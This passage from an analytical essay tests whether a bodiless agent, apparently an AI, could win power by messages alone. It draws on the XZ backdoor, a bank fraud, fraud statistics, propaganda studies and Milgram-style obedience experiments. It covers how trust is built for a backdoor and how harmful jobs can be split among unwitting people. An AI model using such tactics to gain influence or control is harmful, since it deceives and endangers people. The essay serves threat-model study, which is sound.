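XZ is a free program for compressing files, included on nearly every computer that runs Linux, the operating system used by most of the world's servers. In 2021 a single unpaid volunteer maintained XZ. That October an account named Jia Tan sent in a small improvement, and then more of them. In the spring of 2022 several other accounts complained that the volunteer was too slow and pressed for someone new to help. Jia Tan was the obvious person to ask, and by early 2023 the account could publish new versions of the program.

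In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden way into the computers that ran it. On 29 March Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, warned the public. He had been investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. The version had reached only some test releases of Linux, and their makers withdrew it. Otherwise, it would probably have been on many ordinary servers within a few months.

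Jia Tan earned a good reputation through more than two years of mostly real and useful work. Anyone could have inspected XZ, but people rarely recheck the work of a colleague who has been reliable for that long, so they trusted the author instead. For the AI-written proofs of October 2026, people relied on checking rather than on trust in the author.

The complaining accounts also contributed to the outcome. They left almost no other trace online, and investigators suspect that whoever ran Jia Tan ran them too. A volunteer will reasonably take a complaint more seriously when it comes from several strangers than from one, but that inference fails if the strangers are all the same person, as with the adviser who writes under two names.

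Nobody has publicly identified the people behind the account. Many security researchers suspect a government, because few others would pay for two years of patient work before any return, though one determined person could have done most of it. Whoever it was had nearly complete control until the day Freund published his warning, because computers run the instructions they receive, while crowds and investors interpret a message in their own way.

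### A bank in Kansas

Heartland Tri-State Bank lent mainly to farmers and was based in Elkhart, Kansas, a town of about 2,000 people. It failed in July 2023. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024), the chief executive had sent about $47.1 million of the bank's money to an apparent "pig butchering" scam. In this kind of fraud, a stranger befriends the victim online, recommends a cryptocurrency investment, and shows them invented profits to persuade them to put in increasing sums.

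Heartland's chief executive, Shan Hanes, was making small cryptocurrency transfers by January 2023. Between 30 May and 7 July he had the bank send ten wires of $1.4 million to $10.3 million each to a cryptocurrency account in his name, and he passed the money on from there. These payments were strange for a farm lender that had sent 16 wires in April 2022, only one of them above $1 million. To cover the ten wires, Heartland used up almost all its credit at another bank and borrowed about $21 million more from a federal home loan bank.

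The bank required at least two employees to handle each wire and barred anyone from sending more than $5 million a day. Three of the first seven wires exceeded that limit. On 24 June the board lowered it to $3 million, and the last three wires exceeded the new limit. Staff approved the wires anyway. Hanes had worked at the bank for about 30 years, was one of its larger shareholders, and was prominent in the town. The Federal Reserve OIG thinks this made his subordinates reluctant to question him.

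The fraudsters needed to persuade only Hanes, because his staff followed his orders. Hoax callers who give orders by telephone have to impersonate someone in authority, but these orders came from the real chief executive. His staff were in the same position as the laboratory technician whose own manager sends the order.

The bank's chief financial officer alerted regulators on 21 July, and the state closed the bank a week later. Its failure cost the national deposit insurance fund about $54 million. In 2024, a court sentenced Hanes to more than 24 years in prison. The inspector general's review does not identify the fraudsters. An analyst thought the authorities might recover $8 to $12 million.

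This case has the clearest counterfactual of the five. Examiners had rated the bank satisfactory in 2022, and it had plenty of capital in March 2023, so without the messages it would almost certainly have survived the year. The fraudsters got the money they wanted, but they had no reason to want the bank to fail and presumably would have preferred it to stay open longer.

### Fraud in bulk

Heartland's loss was a tiny part of the total. In 2025 people reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and $17.7 billion of this came from online fraud, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Dividing losses by complaints shows which approaches bring in the most:

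| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,370 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,130 |

In business email compromise, the fraudster poses as someone the victim already deals with, such as a supplier or a lawyer. Investment fraud often involves weeks of friendly conversation. Each brings in about a hundred times as much per complaint as phishing, which mostly consists of mass messages. Part of the gap exists because many people who report phishing have lost nothing. Even so, posing as a known contact or talking with a victim for weeks appears to earn far more than sending a single clever email.

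The figure for extortion is surprisingly low, given how often writers on AI risk mention blackmail. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images, with reported losses of about $44 million, or under $700 a report. People who pay blackmailers may be less likely to tell the FBI, and blackmailers can demand things other than money. But by these figures, criminals make much more from false promises than from threats.

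Fraudsters also get strangers to do physical work and move money. Some send couriers to collect gold from victims' homes, and about 725 complaints of this kind totaled $312 million. In March 2025, an elderly person in Missouri who was buying a property received a fake email from the "title company" and wired $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner was also a victim, and had received other messages with instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people to get remote IT jobs under false pretences, and companies have paid them and given them network access.

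The organisations behind these messages are often large and brutal. According to the FBI, criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force victims of human trafficking to do the work. The target sees only messages, but the scams rely on physical force against the person typing, which counts against treating them as the work of a lone talker. However, the gangs need captive workers because long conversations take a lot of labour, and a program that could hold those conversations would remove that need.

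Nobody knows how many attempts fail. The FBI counts complaints, and people don't usually report fraudulent emails they delete. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) points out that an unknown number of victims never report their losses. A rough calculation suggests that the failure rate is very high. If only one victim in ten complains, the 452,868 complaints of online fraud represent about 4.5 million victims. If each of about 270 million American adults receives 100 fraudulent messages a year, then about one message in 6,000 succeeds. Both assumptions are guesses, but even if the true success rate were 60 times higher, only one message in 100 would succeed.

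Fraudsters can tolerate a low success rate because messages are cheap. At a tenth of a cent each, 6,000 messages cost $6, while the average loss per fraud complaint was about $39,000. Failures matter more in a scam that takes weeks of conversation, because each one wastes somebody's time.

Some attempts fail late, after the victim has been convinced. In 2025 the FBI tried to stop payments in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze 58% of the money. The FBI also contacted 3,780 people who it believed were in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. Because these people had already fallen for the scam, the figure doesn't measure how many people see through the first message, but it suggests that those who don't rarely realize it in time on their own.

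### Which premises gain support

| | Garbo | Nakamoto | Q | Jia Tan | Heartland's fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Helped keep 21 divisions away from Normandy | A currency worth $2.5 trillion at its peak | A mass movement, some of it violent | Control of a program on most servers | $47.1 million and a failed bank |
| Time to win trust | Months for the first reports, about three years for the big lie | Little needed, as readers could check | Weeks for promoters, months for crowds | Over a year | Under five months before the first large wire |
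| Behind the persona | His wife, then British intelligence | Apparently one skilled programmer or a small group | Promoters and a message board | Unknown, perhaps a government | Unknown, probably organised crime |
| Ending | Never exposed during the war | Fell silent in 2011 | Fell silent in 2020, then a few posts in 2022 | Exposed after five weeks | Bank closed, fraudsters not identified |
| Control over the result | High over beliefs, lower over actions | Very little | Very little | Nearly complete until exposure | High |

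Access is the premise that an agent without a body can send the same words as a person. These cases support it much better than those of famous orators do. Hitler's listeners saw and heard him, and Khomeini's followers had known of him for 15 years. The volunteer who ran XZ and the first people to run Bitcoin had only text and code to judge by. Anything that could write the same text and code would have looked the same to them. The main exceptions are the moments when somebody had to be there in person, as Araceli Pujol was in Lisbon.

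These cases also give the best evidence so far for the weaker reading of Credit, that a good enough talker can acquire standing by talking. Jia Tan began with none and earned it by being useful. Garbo earned his with true reports that came too late to matter. Heartland's fraudsters never acquired any at the bank and used Hanes's instead. The strong reading, that circumstances make little difference, is no better supported than before. Garbo told the Germans what they already expected, Jia Tan approached an overworked volunteer, and Q had rivals with similar stories who failed to gain a following.

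The cases are less informative about Skill. Nakamoto and Harris were plainly very good at what they did, but the fraud figures show that people of ordinary ability can take billions of dollars a year by trying often enough.

Selection bias is still a problem, as it was with the prophets, though here it partly runs in the opposite direction. Jia Tan is famous because the plan failed, and Freund might easily have ignored the half-second delay that led him to discover it. A persona that nobody has ever suspected would not be on any list of cases.

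Of these personas, Nakamoto and Q influenced the most people but had the least control over what those people did. Jia Tan had much tighter control over a single program, and Heartland's fraudsters over a single bank, but only until somebody noticed. Garbo came closest to having both a large effect and control over it, and he had the help of a government that was reading the other side's messages.

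## Natural experiments on speeches, radio and film

Garbo sent his big lie to a single high command, so nobody can compare commanders who received it with commanders who did not. Broadcasts make such comparisons possible. A hill may block a station's signal to one village but not to the next. Both villages share the same government, grievances and economic slump. If they were alike before the broadcasts began and behave differently afterwards, the broadcasts are the likely reason.

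The method has two weaknesses. Places that receive a message often differ from places that don't, because stations build transmitters near large audiences and politicians hold rallies where they expect to gain from them. Researchers therefore look for cases where reception was close to accidental. The method also measures only differences between places. If everybody reads about a speech the next day and it changes minds equally across the country, the comparison won't show the effect.

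### The persuasion rate

A television station with few viewers cannot swing many votes, even if it convinces everyone who watches. To compare messages with different audiences, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, use the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already convinced:

*f* = (*y*T − *y*C)/(*e*T − *e*C) × 1/(1 − *y*0)

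T is the group the sender targets, and C is a comparison group. In each group, *y* is the share of people who do what the message asks, and *e* is the share who receive the message. The last symbol, *y*0, is the share who would have done what the message asks without any message. Researchers usually cannot observe *y*0, so they use *y*C instead.

Suppose a campaign posts a reminder to vote to 1,000 people, and 810 of them vote. In a similar group that gets no reminder, 800 out of 1,000 vote. A gain of one percentage point looks feeble. But suppose only 100 people read the reminder, and 80 of those would have voted anyway. The reminder could persuade only the other 20, and it persuaded ten of them:

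*f* = (0.81 − 0.80)/(0.10 − 0) × 1/(1 − 0.80) = 0.5, or 50%.

The same survey of the evidence gives rates for real messages, including these:

| Message | Behaviour without and with it | Extra people reached | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News on local cable, US, 2000 | Republican vote: 56.0% and 56.4% | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| NTV, an independent Russian channel, 1999 | Opposition vote: 16.8% and 19.0% | 19.9% | 10.2% |
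| Free *Washington Post*, Virginia, 2005 | Democratic vote: 56.0% and 67.2% | 92% | 20.0% |
| Canvasser at the door, New Haven, 1998 | Turnout: 44.8% and 47.2% | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| Cards by post, New Haven, 1998 | Turnout: 42.2% and 42.8% | Assumed 100% | 1.0% |
| Calls from a youth voting group, US, 2000 | Turnout: 66.0% and 71.1% | 73.7% | 20.5% |

(The first three rows use a variant of the formula, because news can make people switch party or turn out when they would have stayed at home.)

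Fox News added less than half a point to the Republican vote and the *Post* added 11 points to the Democratic one, but most of that gap comes from how many extra people each reached. Telephone callers in one sample, using communication alone, did about as well as doorstep canvassers. Calls in another sample had a persuasion rate of only 4.5%, and calls from marketing firms did much worse than personal ones.

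These rates may be too high. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a 2023 paper on the formula, warns that it often overstates the true rate. This can happen when the people who receive a message are harder or easier to move than the average person in *y*0. If 50 rather than 20 of the 100 people who read the reminder would otherwise have stayed at home, persuading ten of them is a rate of 20%, but the formula still gives 50%.

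### Hitler's rallies

Hitler is the favourite example of people who think words alone can win power, and he toured Germany while it was still holding elections. Bavaria banned him from speaking in public in 1925, and many other German states did the same. Between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban, and the election of March 1933, he made 455 public appearances, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. His party's share of the vote rose from less than 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932.

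To find out whether the speeches caused the rise, Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, compared about 1,000 counties and boroughs. Hitler favoured populous places and, once he began campaigning by plane in April 1932, places near an airfield. So they estimated each county's chance of a visit and paired visited counties with unvisited ones that had about the same chance. They counted a county as visited if its main town was within ten kilometres of a speech, and left out counties just beyond that, whose residents might have travelled to hear him. Then they compared how the vote in each pair changed from one election to the next.

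Most of the differences between the places Hitler visited and the matched places were smaller than 1% of eligible voters, and hardly any were statistically distinguishable from zero. In July 1932, when the Nazis made their biggest gains, they did slightly worse in the visited places. In 1930 turnout grew by 2.4 points less in the visited places, and the Communists suffered most. Selb and Munzert think Nazi violence around the rallies may have kept opponents at home. If so, the violence rather than the speeches caused the smaller rise in turnout.

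The exception was the presidential run-off of April 1932. Paul von Hindenburg, the 84-year-old incumbent, did not campaign himself and had limited campaigning to the six days before the vote. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances, sometimes five in a day. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's inflammatory campaign speeches weren't the deciding factor in Nazi Party rise*, he gained one to two points in the places where he spoke, but he still lost the election by 53% to 37%.

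Nobody recorded who attended, so the study uses distance from the speech as a proxy for hearing it. This matters less because neither repeated visits nor bigger crowds made a clear difference. A more serious worry is that Hitler's fame as a speaker may have won votes everywhere, including in the unvisited counties. Selb and Munzert think this is unlikely to have hidden much of the speeches' effect, since the public media were mostly hostile to him, his party's own paper sold few copies and the rest of the press was local. The study measured only votes, though the rallies may also have raised money, recruited members and made the party look energetic.

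### The same transmitters, opposite messages

German radio is a better test of control over a channel, because control of it changed hands. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, divide its history into three periods. Until 1929 the stations carried almost no politics. From 1929 the government used them to promote its own side, and Nazi politicians spoke on air only four times before Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In the five weeks from then until the March election, Hitler spoke 16 times, and the only other party on air was his coalition partner.

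Areas with good reception were more urban than the rest and differed in other ways too. But if those differences explained the voting, they should have pushed it the same way throughout. Instead, reception had no detectable effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, reduced its growth in 1930 and increased it in 1933. Adena and colleagues estimate what would have happened if nobody had had a radio:

| Election | Slant of the radio | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio | Persuasion rate |
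|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Pro-government | 18.2% | 22.3% | 36.8% |
| March 1933 | Pro-Nazi | 43.9% | 41.0% | 9.8% |

The Nazis therefore lost more votes from being kept off the radio in 1930 than they gained from controlling it in 1933. The 2.9 percentage points they gained were still about a quarter of the rise in their vote share since November 1932.

Several differences may help explain why a struggling democratic government broadcast more persuasively than Joseph Goebbels, the Nazis' propaganda chief. The Nazis' 1933 campaign lasted only five weeks and targeted poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, since they can stay at home. The study of NTV in Russia shows a similar gap, with a rate of 65% for turning people against the government party. Both German rates are rough because they assume that four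 voters listened to each registered set.

The estimate for 1933 may also attribute to radio some of the effect of Nazi repression. By March the Nazis were arresting Communists and attacking Social Democrats' meetings, and they may have done so more thoroughly in areas with good radio reception.

Later in the 1930s, Nazi radio increased both deportations of Jews, which at that stage often began with a neighbour's denunciation, and the number of anti-Semitic letters that readers sent to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The effect was strongest in towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In towns that had a Jewish community at that time but no such massacre, the broadcasts reduced both deportations and letters. Attitudes may not last six centuries, but the broadcasts also worked better in places that had voted for extreme nationalists in 1924.

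### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized control of the government and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. They had killed at least 500,000 people by July. The radio station RTLM, which members of the same movement had founded the year before, urged listeners to join the killing.

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills to estimate the station's effect. He compared villages in the same district, controlling for altitude and distance from the transmitter, so the remaining differences in reception came mostly from hilltops blocking the signal. He measured violence by the number of people village courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised militia violence and 433,000 for other attacks.

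Villages with full reception had 62–69% more prosecutions than villages with none. Nationwide, he attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or 10% of the total. The station accounted for 29% of militia violence and 6.5% of other violence. Most of the effect on militia violence occurred in villages within ten kilometres of good reception, rather than in the listeners' own villages. This fits the killers' accounts of militias arriving from nearby hills to recruit and lead attacks. The broadcasts apparently influenced a limited number of men, who then influenced others in person.

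The other national station, Radio Rwanda, was much less extreme, and its reception had no such effect. That makes it unlikely that villages with good reception were simply more violent or more eager to prosecute.

RTLM stirred up hatred, but it also told listeners that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis, and that Hutus who refused to take part would be treated as accomplices of the enemy. Both statements were credible because soldiers and militias were already killing Hutus who opposed the genocide. Much of the message was therefore accurate information about what armed men would do. The same statements from a station with no army behind it would have been false, and listeners could soon have seen that.

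The political scientist Scott Straus thinks writers have exaggerated the station's importance. He interviewed more than 200 perpetrators, and most said radio was not the main reason they joined in. They described local leaders and young toughs recruiting men face to face. In Straus's view, the broadcasts spurred on some hard-liners and reinforced what local leaders were already saying, but they mattered only because of the violence around them. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out that an estimate such as Yanagizawa-Drott's cannot refute this. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated what the station added to a genocide that a government was already carrying out, so we can infer little from his estimate about what the station would have done in a country at peace.

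Gordon Danning objects that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could hear RTLM, not whether they listened. Nobody has figures on listening, and only about a third of households owned a radio. This is a fair reason for doubt, but a poor measure of listening would normally make a real effect look smaller. Reception would have to be correlated with some other cause of violence or of prosecutions to produce a false effect. Yanagizawa-Drott found no link between reception and the village features he could check, such as population and distance to a main road. A separate household survey also showed more deaths where reception was good. The 10% figure is still rough, because prosecutions are an imperfect record of who took part.

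Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN force in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam the station. The US Defense Department estimated that jamming would cost about $4 million, and the US government decided against it.

### A radio priest and a film

Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, drew tens of millions of American radio listeners in the 1930s. He held no political office, whereas RTLM and the Nazi stations spoke for governments. Coughlin supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but had turned against him by 1936. Tianyi Wang's *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021) compared counties where the terrain helped Coughlin's signal with counties where it hindered it. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between counties, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was about two percentage points lower. The effect was larger in counties with more Catholics.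 As in Germany, the speaker's change of side helps rule out the possibility that his listeners had always been different from other voters.

That is a big effect for one broadcaster, but Coughlin did not get what he wanted. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. Coughlin had promised to leave the air if his candidate, William Lemke, got fewer than nine million votes, and Lemke got fewer than one million. Coughlin's listeners could also hear Roosevelt, who was an excellent radio speaker.

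Film is harder to study because cinemas are not located at random. *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) portrays the Ku Klux Klan as heroes who rescue white Southerners from Black criminals. It toured the United States as a roadshow for about five years, reaching different counties at different times. In *The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate*, Desmond Ang (2023) found that lynchings and race riots rose about fivefold in a county in the month after the film arrived. Such attacks were rare in any one county and month, so the increase is estimated from a small number of events.

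Ang also found that the film increased local support for the Klan in the 1920s. Promoters chose where to send the film, so he compared places that already had a suitable theatre before its release with places that did not. This is weaker evidence than the timing of the attacks, since towns with large theatres may have differed in other ways. The Klan's growth also required organisers, who earned a commission for each member they signed up.

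The director, D. W. Griffith, gave no orders and led no organisation. He seems to have had as little control over his audience's actions as Q had.

### Campaigns that barely moved anyone

The study of campaigns in America began partly in response to Nazi propaganda. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee from Europe, surveyed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential election to see whether propaganda could sway them as it had seemed to sway Germans. Very few changed sides over months of campaigning, and most became surer of the views they had started with. For decades afterwards, researchers assumed that mass communication had minimal effects. Advertisers had similar disappointments. When the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising between markets in the early 1960s, sales rose both where it spent more and where it spent less.

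Better experiments have not overturned this finding for general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on leaflets, calls, canvassing and advertising. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. Contact could shift opinions months before an election, but the change had usually faded by polling day. Effects were larger in primaries and referendums, where voters cannot rely on party labels. They also found exceptions when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would care.

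These results are consistent with the high rates for door-to-door canvassing and telephone calls. Those rates measured whether people voted at all, and reminding a supporter to vote is much easier than winning over an opponent.

Gregory Eady and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2023) studied a foreign campaign conducted entirely through messages, in which employees of a Russian company posed as Americans on Twitter before the 2016 US election. They used survey answers from about 1,500 American users, taken in April and October, and records of the posts that could have reached them. About 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans saw the most posts from these accounts, but everybody saw far more from American politicians and news organisations. Changes in opinions and votes were not noticeably different between users with more exposure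 and those with less.

A sample of that size cannot rule out a very small effect, and fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the election. The study also left out Facebook and the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats and leaked. Those emails had much more influence on the news, because journalists could use them regardless of who had supplied them.

### When a broadcast moves people

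Messages had their largest effects on audiences already inclined to agree. Nazi radio worked best in towns with a history of anti-Semitism and backfired in towns without one, and Coughlin did best among his fellow Catholics. This limits how much a speaker gains by reaching more people, since some of the extra listeners will move the other way. It also helps explain why Russian accounts that mostly reached convinced Republicans changed so little. Those users already intended to vote the way the accounts encouraged, so the accounts had almost nobody to persuade.

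Control of the channel also helped. The German government did well while it kept the Nazis off the air, and Hitler had his one clear success as a campaigner in a week when his opponent stayed silent. In Rwanda, RTLM had less effect where more people could read, perhaps because they could get other news from newspapers. American campaigns, by contrast, face opponents who answer them. But a broadcaster can have influence without a monopoly. NTV was the only major Russian network that did not back the government in 1999, and it still won over about a tenth of the people it reached who did not already support the opposition. A lone dissenting station may benefit from being the only source of something people want to hear, but the authorities can take it over, as the Russian state did with NTV in 2001.

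The effects on violence were largest where people had reason to think nobody would punish them. RTLM's broadcasters told listeners this explicitly. White audiences of *The Birth of a Nation* knew that courts hardly ever convicted a lynch mob, and the film presented a lynching as justice. A broadcast like this can also coordinate people, because each listener knows that others have heard it. Militia violence in Rwanda rose sharply where most of a village had reception, but hardly rose where only a small part did. But permission is not the whole explanation. Adena and colleagues argue that if Nazi radio had only told people they could get away with attacking Jews, it would not have reduced hostility anywhere. It did reduce hostility in some towns, so listeners there must have been reacting to the message itself.

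Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. Regimes that silence their rivals also tend to let their supporters go unpunished, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Researchers also choose famous broadcasters to study, and a paper that finds a large effect is easier to publish than one that finds none.

### Did Hitler conquer by oratory?

Hitler was much the same speaker in May 1928, when his party won 2.6% of the vote, as in July 1932, when it won 37.3%. The Depression began between those elections, and Selb and Munzert put far more weight on mass unemployment and weak democratic institutions than on his speeches. In the formula *f*(*s*, *c*) for the size of an outcome, *c* changed enormously while *s* hardly changed.

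Hitler became chancellor because Hindenburg appointed him, not because he had won over the electorate. His party's vote had fallen to 33.1% in November 1932, two months earlier. He gained control of the radio and the police, and the power to ban other parties, only after he took office, and his propaganda worked much better once he could also arrest his critics. Alexander's claim that Hitler took over a continent using oratory therefore leaves out most of what made the takeover possible. Hitler's career gives little support to the strong reading of Credit, on which circumstances make little difference.

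These studies don't rule out the weaker reading, because none of them covers the parts of Hitler's career that best support it. He was an unknown soldier when he began speaking in Munich beer halls in 1919, and within two years he was leading the Nazi Party, largely because he drew crowds that nobody else in it could. In January 1933, his appointment as chancellor depended on a handful of politicians around Hindenburg. One of them, the former chancellor Franz von Papen, helped arrange it because he believed he could control Hitler.

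## Experiments on orders given from a distance

Straus's interviews in Rwanda suggested that recruiters who came in person mattered more than the radio. People may find an order easier to ignore when the person giving it isn't there. Psychologists can test this by having someone give the same order in the room and from outside it.

### Milgram's telephone

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of memory. Each volunteer read word pairs to a "learner" strapped into a chair in the next room, and was told to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer. The switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, and the volunteer was supposed to move up one switch after each mistake. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. He grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150, screamed at 270 and fell silent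 after 330. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat told him to go on but made no threats.

In the standard version of Milgram's obedience experiment, the experimenter sat a few feet away, and 26 of 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. When he gave the first instructions in person and the rest by telephone, only nine of 40 did (*Obedience to Authority*, 1974). The drop is 42.5 percentage points, though with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be from about 23 to 62.

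Several participants who received their orders by telephone also cheated by repeatedly giving the lowest shock on the board, and a few assured the experimenter that they were raising the voltage as instructed. Someone giving real orders by telephone would probably have believed them.

When a volunteer had refused over the telephone, the experimenter could often get him to continue by returning to the room. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram attributes this to people's dread of seeming arrogant or rude to somebody's face. If so, the experimenter's reasons were as good by telephone as in person, but refusing him was less awkward. But he also couldn't see the switches when he was on the telephone, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. A machine with a camera could watch the switches, but people might still find it easy to refuse.

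### What else changed obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 volunteers, 43.6% obeyed. The versions varied widely:

| Version | Obeyed |
|---|---|
| Somebody else works the switches, and the volunteer only reads out the words | 37 of 40 |
| Standard, experimenter in the room | 26 of 40 |
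| Experimenter away, fellow volunteer put in charge | 11 of 20 |
| Experimenter away, recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter away, instructions by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter away, fellow volunteer only suggests the shocks | 4 of 20 |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow volunteers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

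(The "fellow volunteers" were actors.)

Haslam and colleagues then estimated the effect of each of 14 features with the others held fixed, and eight made a reliable difference. The experimenter's absence multiplied the odds of obedience by about 0.32. That would lower obedience from the standard version's 65% to about 37%, a smaller fall than in Milgram's own comparison. Explicit orders mattered much more than the experimenter's presence, and an absent speaker can still give them. Obedience also fell when the experimenters contradicted each other, when other volunteers rebelled, and when the volunteer was physically or personally close to the learner.

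The two versions with a fellow volunteer are the most useful on intermediaries. In one, the experimenter put the volunteer in charge of the voltage before leaving, and 11 of 20 people followed him to the end. In the other, the volunteer had no such authority and only suggested the shocks, and 4 of 20 followed him to the end. Haslam and colleagues attribute the low figure to the lack of a direct order, rather than to his being an ordinary volunteer. Whatever the explanation, the experimenter got more obedience by leaving an ordinary person in charge than by telephoning.

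The top row of the table is the most worrying because nearly everyone went along when somebody else pressed the switch. Someone directing people from a distance could exploit this by dividing a harmful job among several people so that each part seems innocent, as fraudsters do when they route stolen money through another victim's account.

The prestige of the institution giving the orders seems to matter little. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, under the name of a company he had made up, 19 of 40 people still obeyed. *Meta-Milgram* finds no reliable effect of the setting. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* describes a more recent experiment in which people obeyed as often when they thought they were helping with a marketing test as when they thought they were helping with scientific research. An invented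 company can therefore be enough to get people to obey, and inventing one takes no physical capability.

Milgram compared versions of his experiment that he had run at different times, whereas Dolinski and Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to rooms with or without the experimenter. According to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024), 69 of 80 obeyed fully when he was in the room, and 59 of 80 when he was not. This drop of 12.5 percentage points is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. For ethical reasons, the researchers stopped each session at 150 volts, so they counted people who would have refused later as obedient. The drop might well have been larger if they had continued past that point.

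### Did the volunteers believe it?

Gina Perry, who co-wrote the synthesis, spent four years on Milgram's archive and came to doubt much of his account. Milgram had written that the experimenter used four set phrases to urge people on, and stopped if the fourth failed. On the tapes, the experimenter prompted one woman 26 times. He brought another woman coffee and waited half an hour until she gave in. Brannigan (2013) reviews these findings in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments* and adds that Perry's evidence is patchy, since she had recordings of only 140 of the 780 sessions.

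Many volunteers also doubted that the learner was in pain. By Perry's account, only half fully believed it, and two thirds of that half disobeyed. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) found that in 18 of the 23 versions, full believers gave weaker shocks on average than everyone else. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

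Milgram answered that people who had behaved badly told themselves afterwards that nobody had been hurt. The volunteers filled in the questionnaires after the experiment, so their answers can't show whether the disbelief came before or after the behaviour. Some volunteers certainly believed the shocks were real. One man searched the death notices in the local paper because he feared he had killed the learner.

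These criticisms weaken the 65% figure more than they weaken the comparison with the telephone version. Volunteers heard the same cover story in both versions, so disbelief would explain the gap only if the experimenter's departure changed how many people believed it. The unscripted pressure is a bigger problem for the comparison, because if the experimenter badgered people more when he was sitting beside them, some of the apparent effect of his presence was due to the extra talking.

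David Kaposi and David Sumeghy have since checked 136 recordings of sessions close to the standard version. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that none of the fully obedient volunteers followed the whole procedure. They pressed every switch, but they skipped or spoiled some other step in 48.4% of the shock sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Volunteers who later quit had broken the rules in 30.6% of their sequences. The experimenter rarely corrected anyone. So even when he gave orders in person, volunteers did the part he insisted on but left much of the rest undone.

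### Doctors' orders

Milgram's volunteers had met the experimenter before he left. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues reported an experiment in which a doctor telephoned hospital nurses who had never met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient an unfamiliar drug at twice the maximum dose printed on the box. Hospital rules forbade her to take such an order by telephone. The drug was a harmless fake, and an observer stopped her before she reached the patient.

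According to the textbook publisher Macmillan, 21 of the 22 nurses would have given the overdose without hesitation. About half of those 21 had noticed that the dose was too high. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and students, 31 said they would refuse, Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports. The psychiatrists Milgram consulted were just as wrong when they predicted that about one volunteer in a thousand would go to 450 volts. People's assurances that they would refuse such an order are therefore poor evidence that they would.

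The nurses who obeyed explained that doctors often gave orders by telephone and got annoyed when nurses questioned them. Calls from strangers claiming to be doctors were an ordinary part of the job, so each nurse started with a high *p*, like the laboratory technician whose own manager sends the order.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977 and got nearly the opposite result. Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards, reports that two of the 18 nurses obeyed. This time the drug was Valium, which nurses knew well, and they were free to talk to colleagues before acting. According to Simply Psychology, Rank and Jacobson thought that knowing what an overdose would do made it easier for a nurse to justify refusing.

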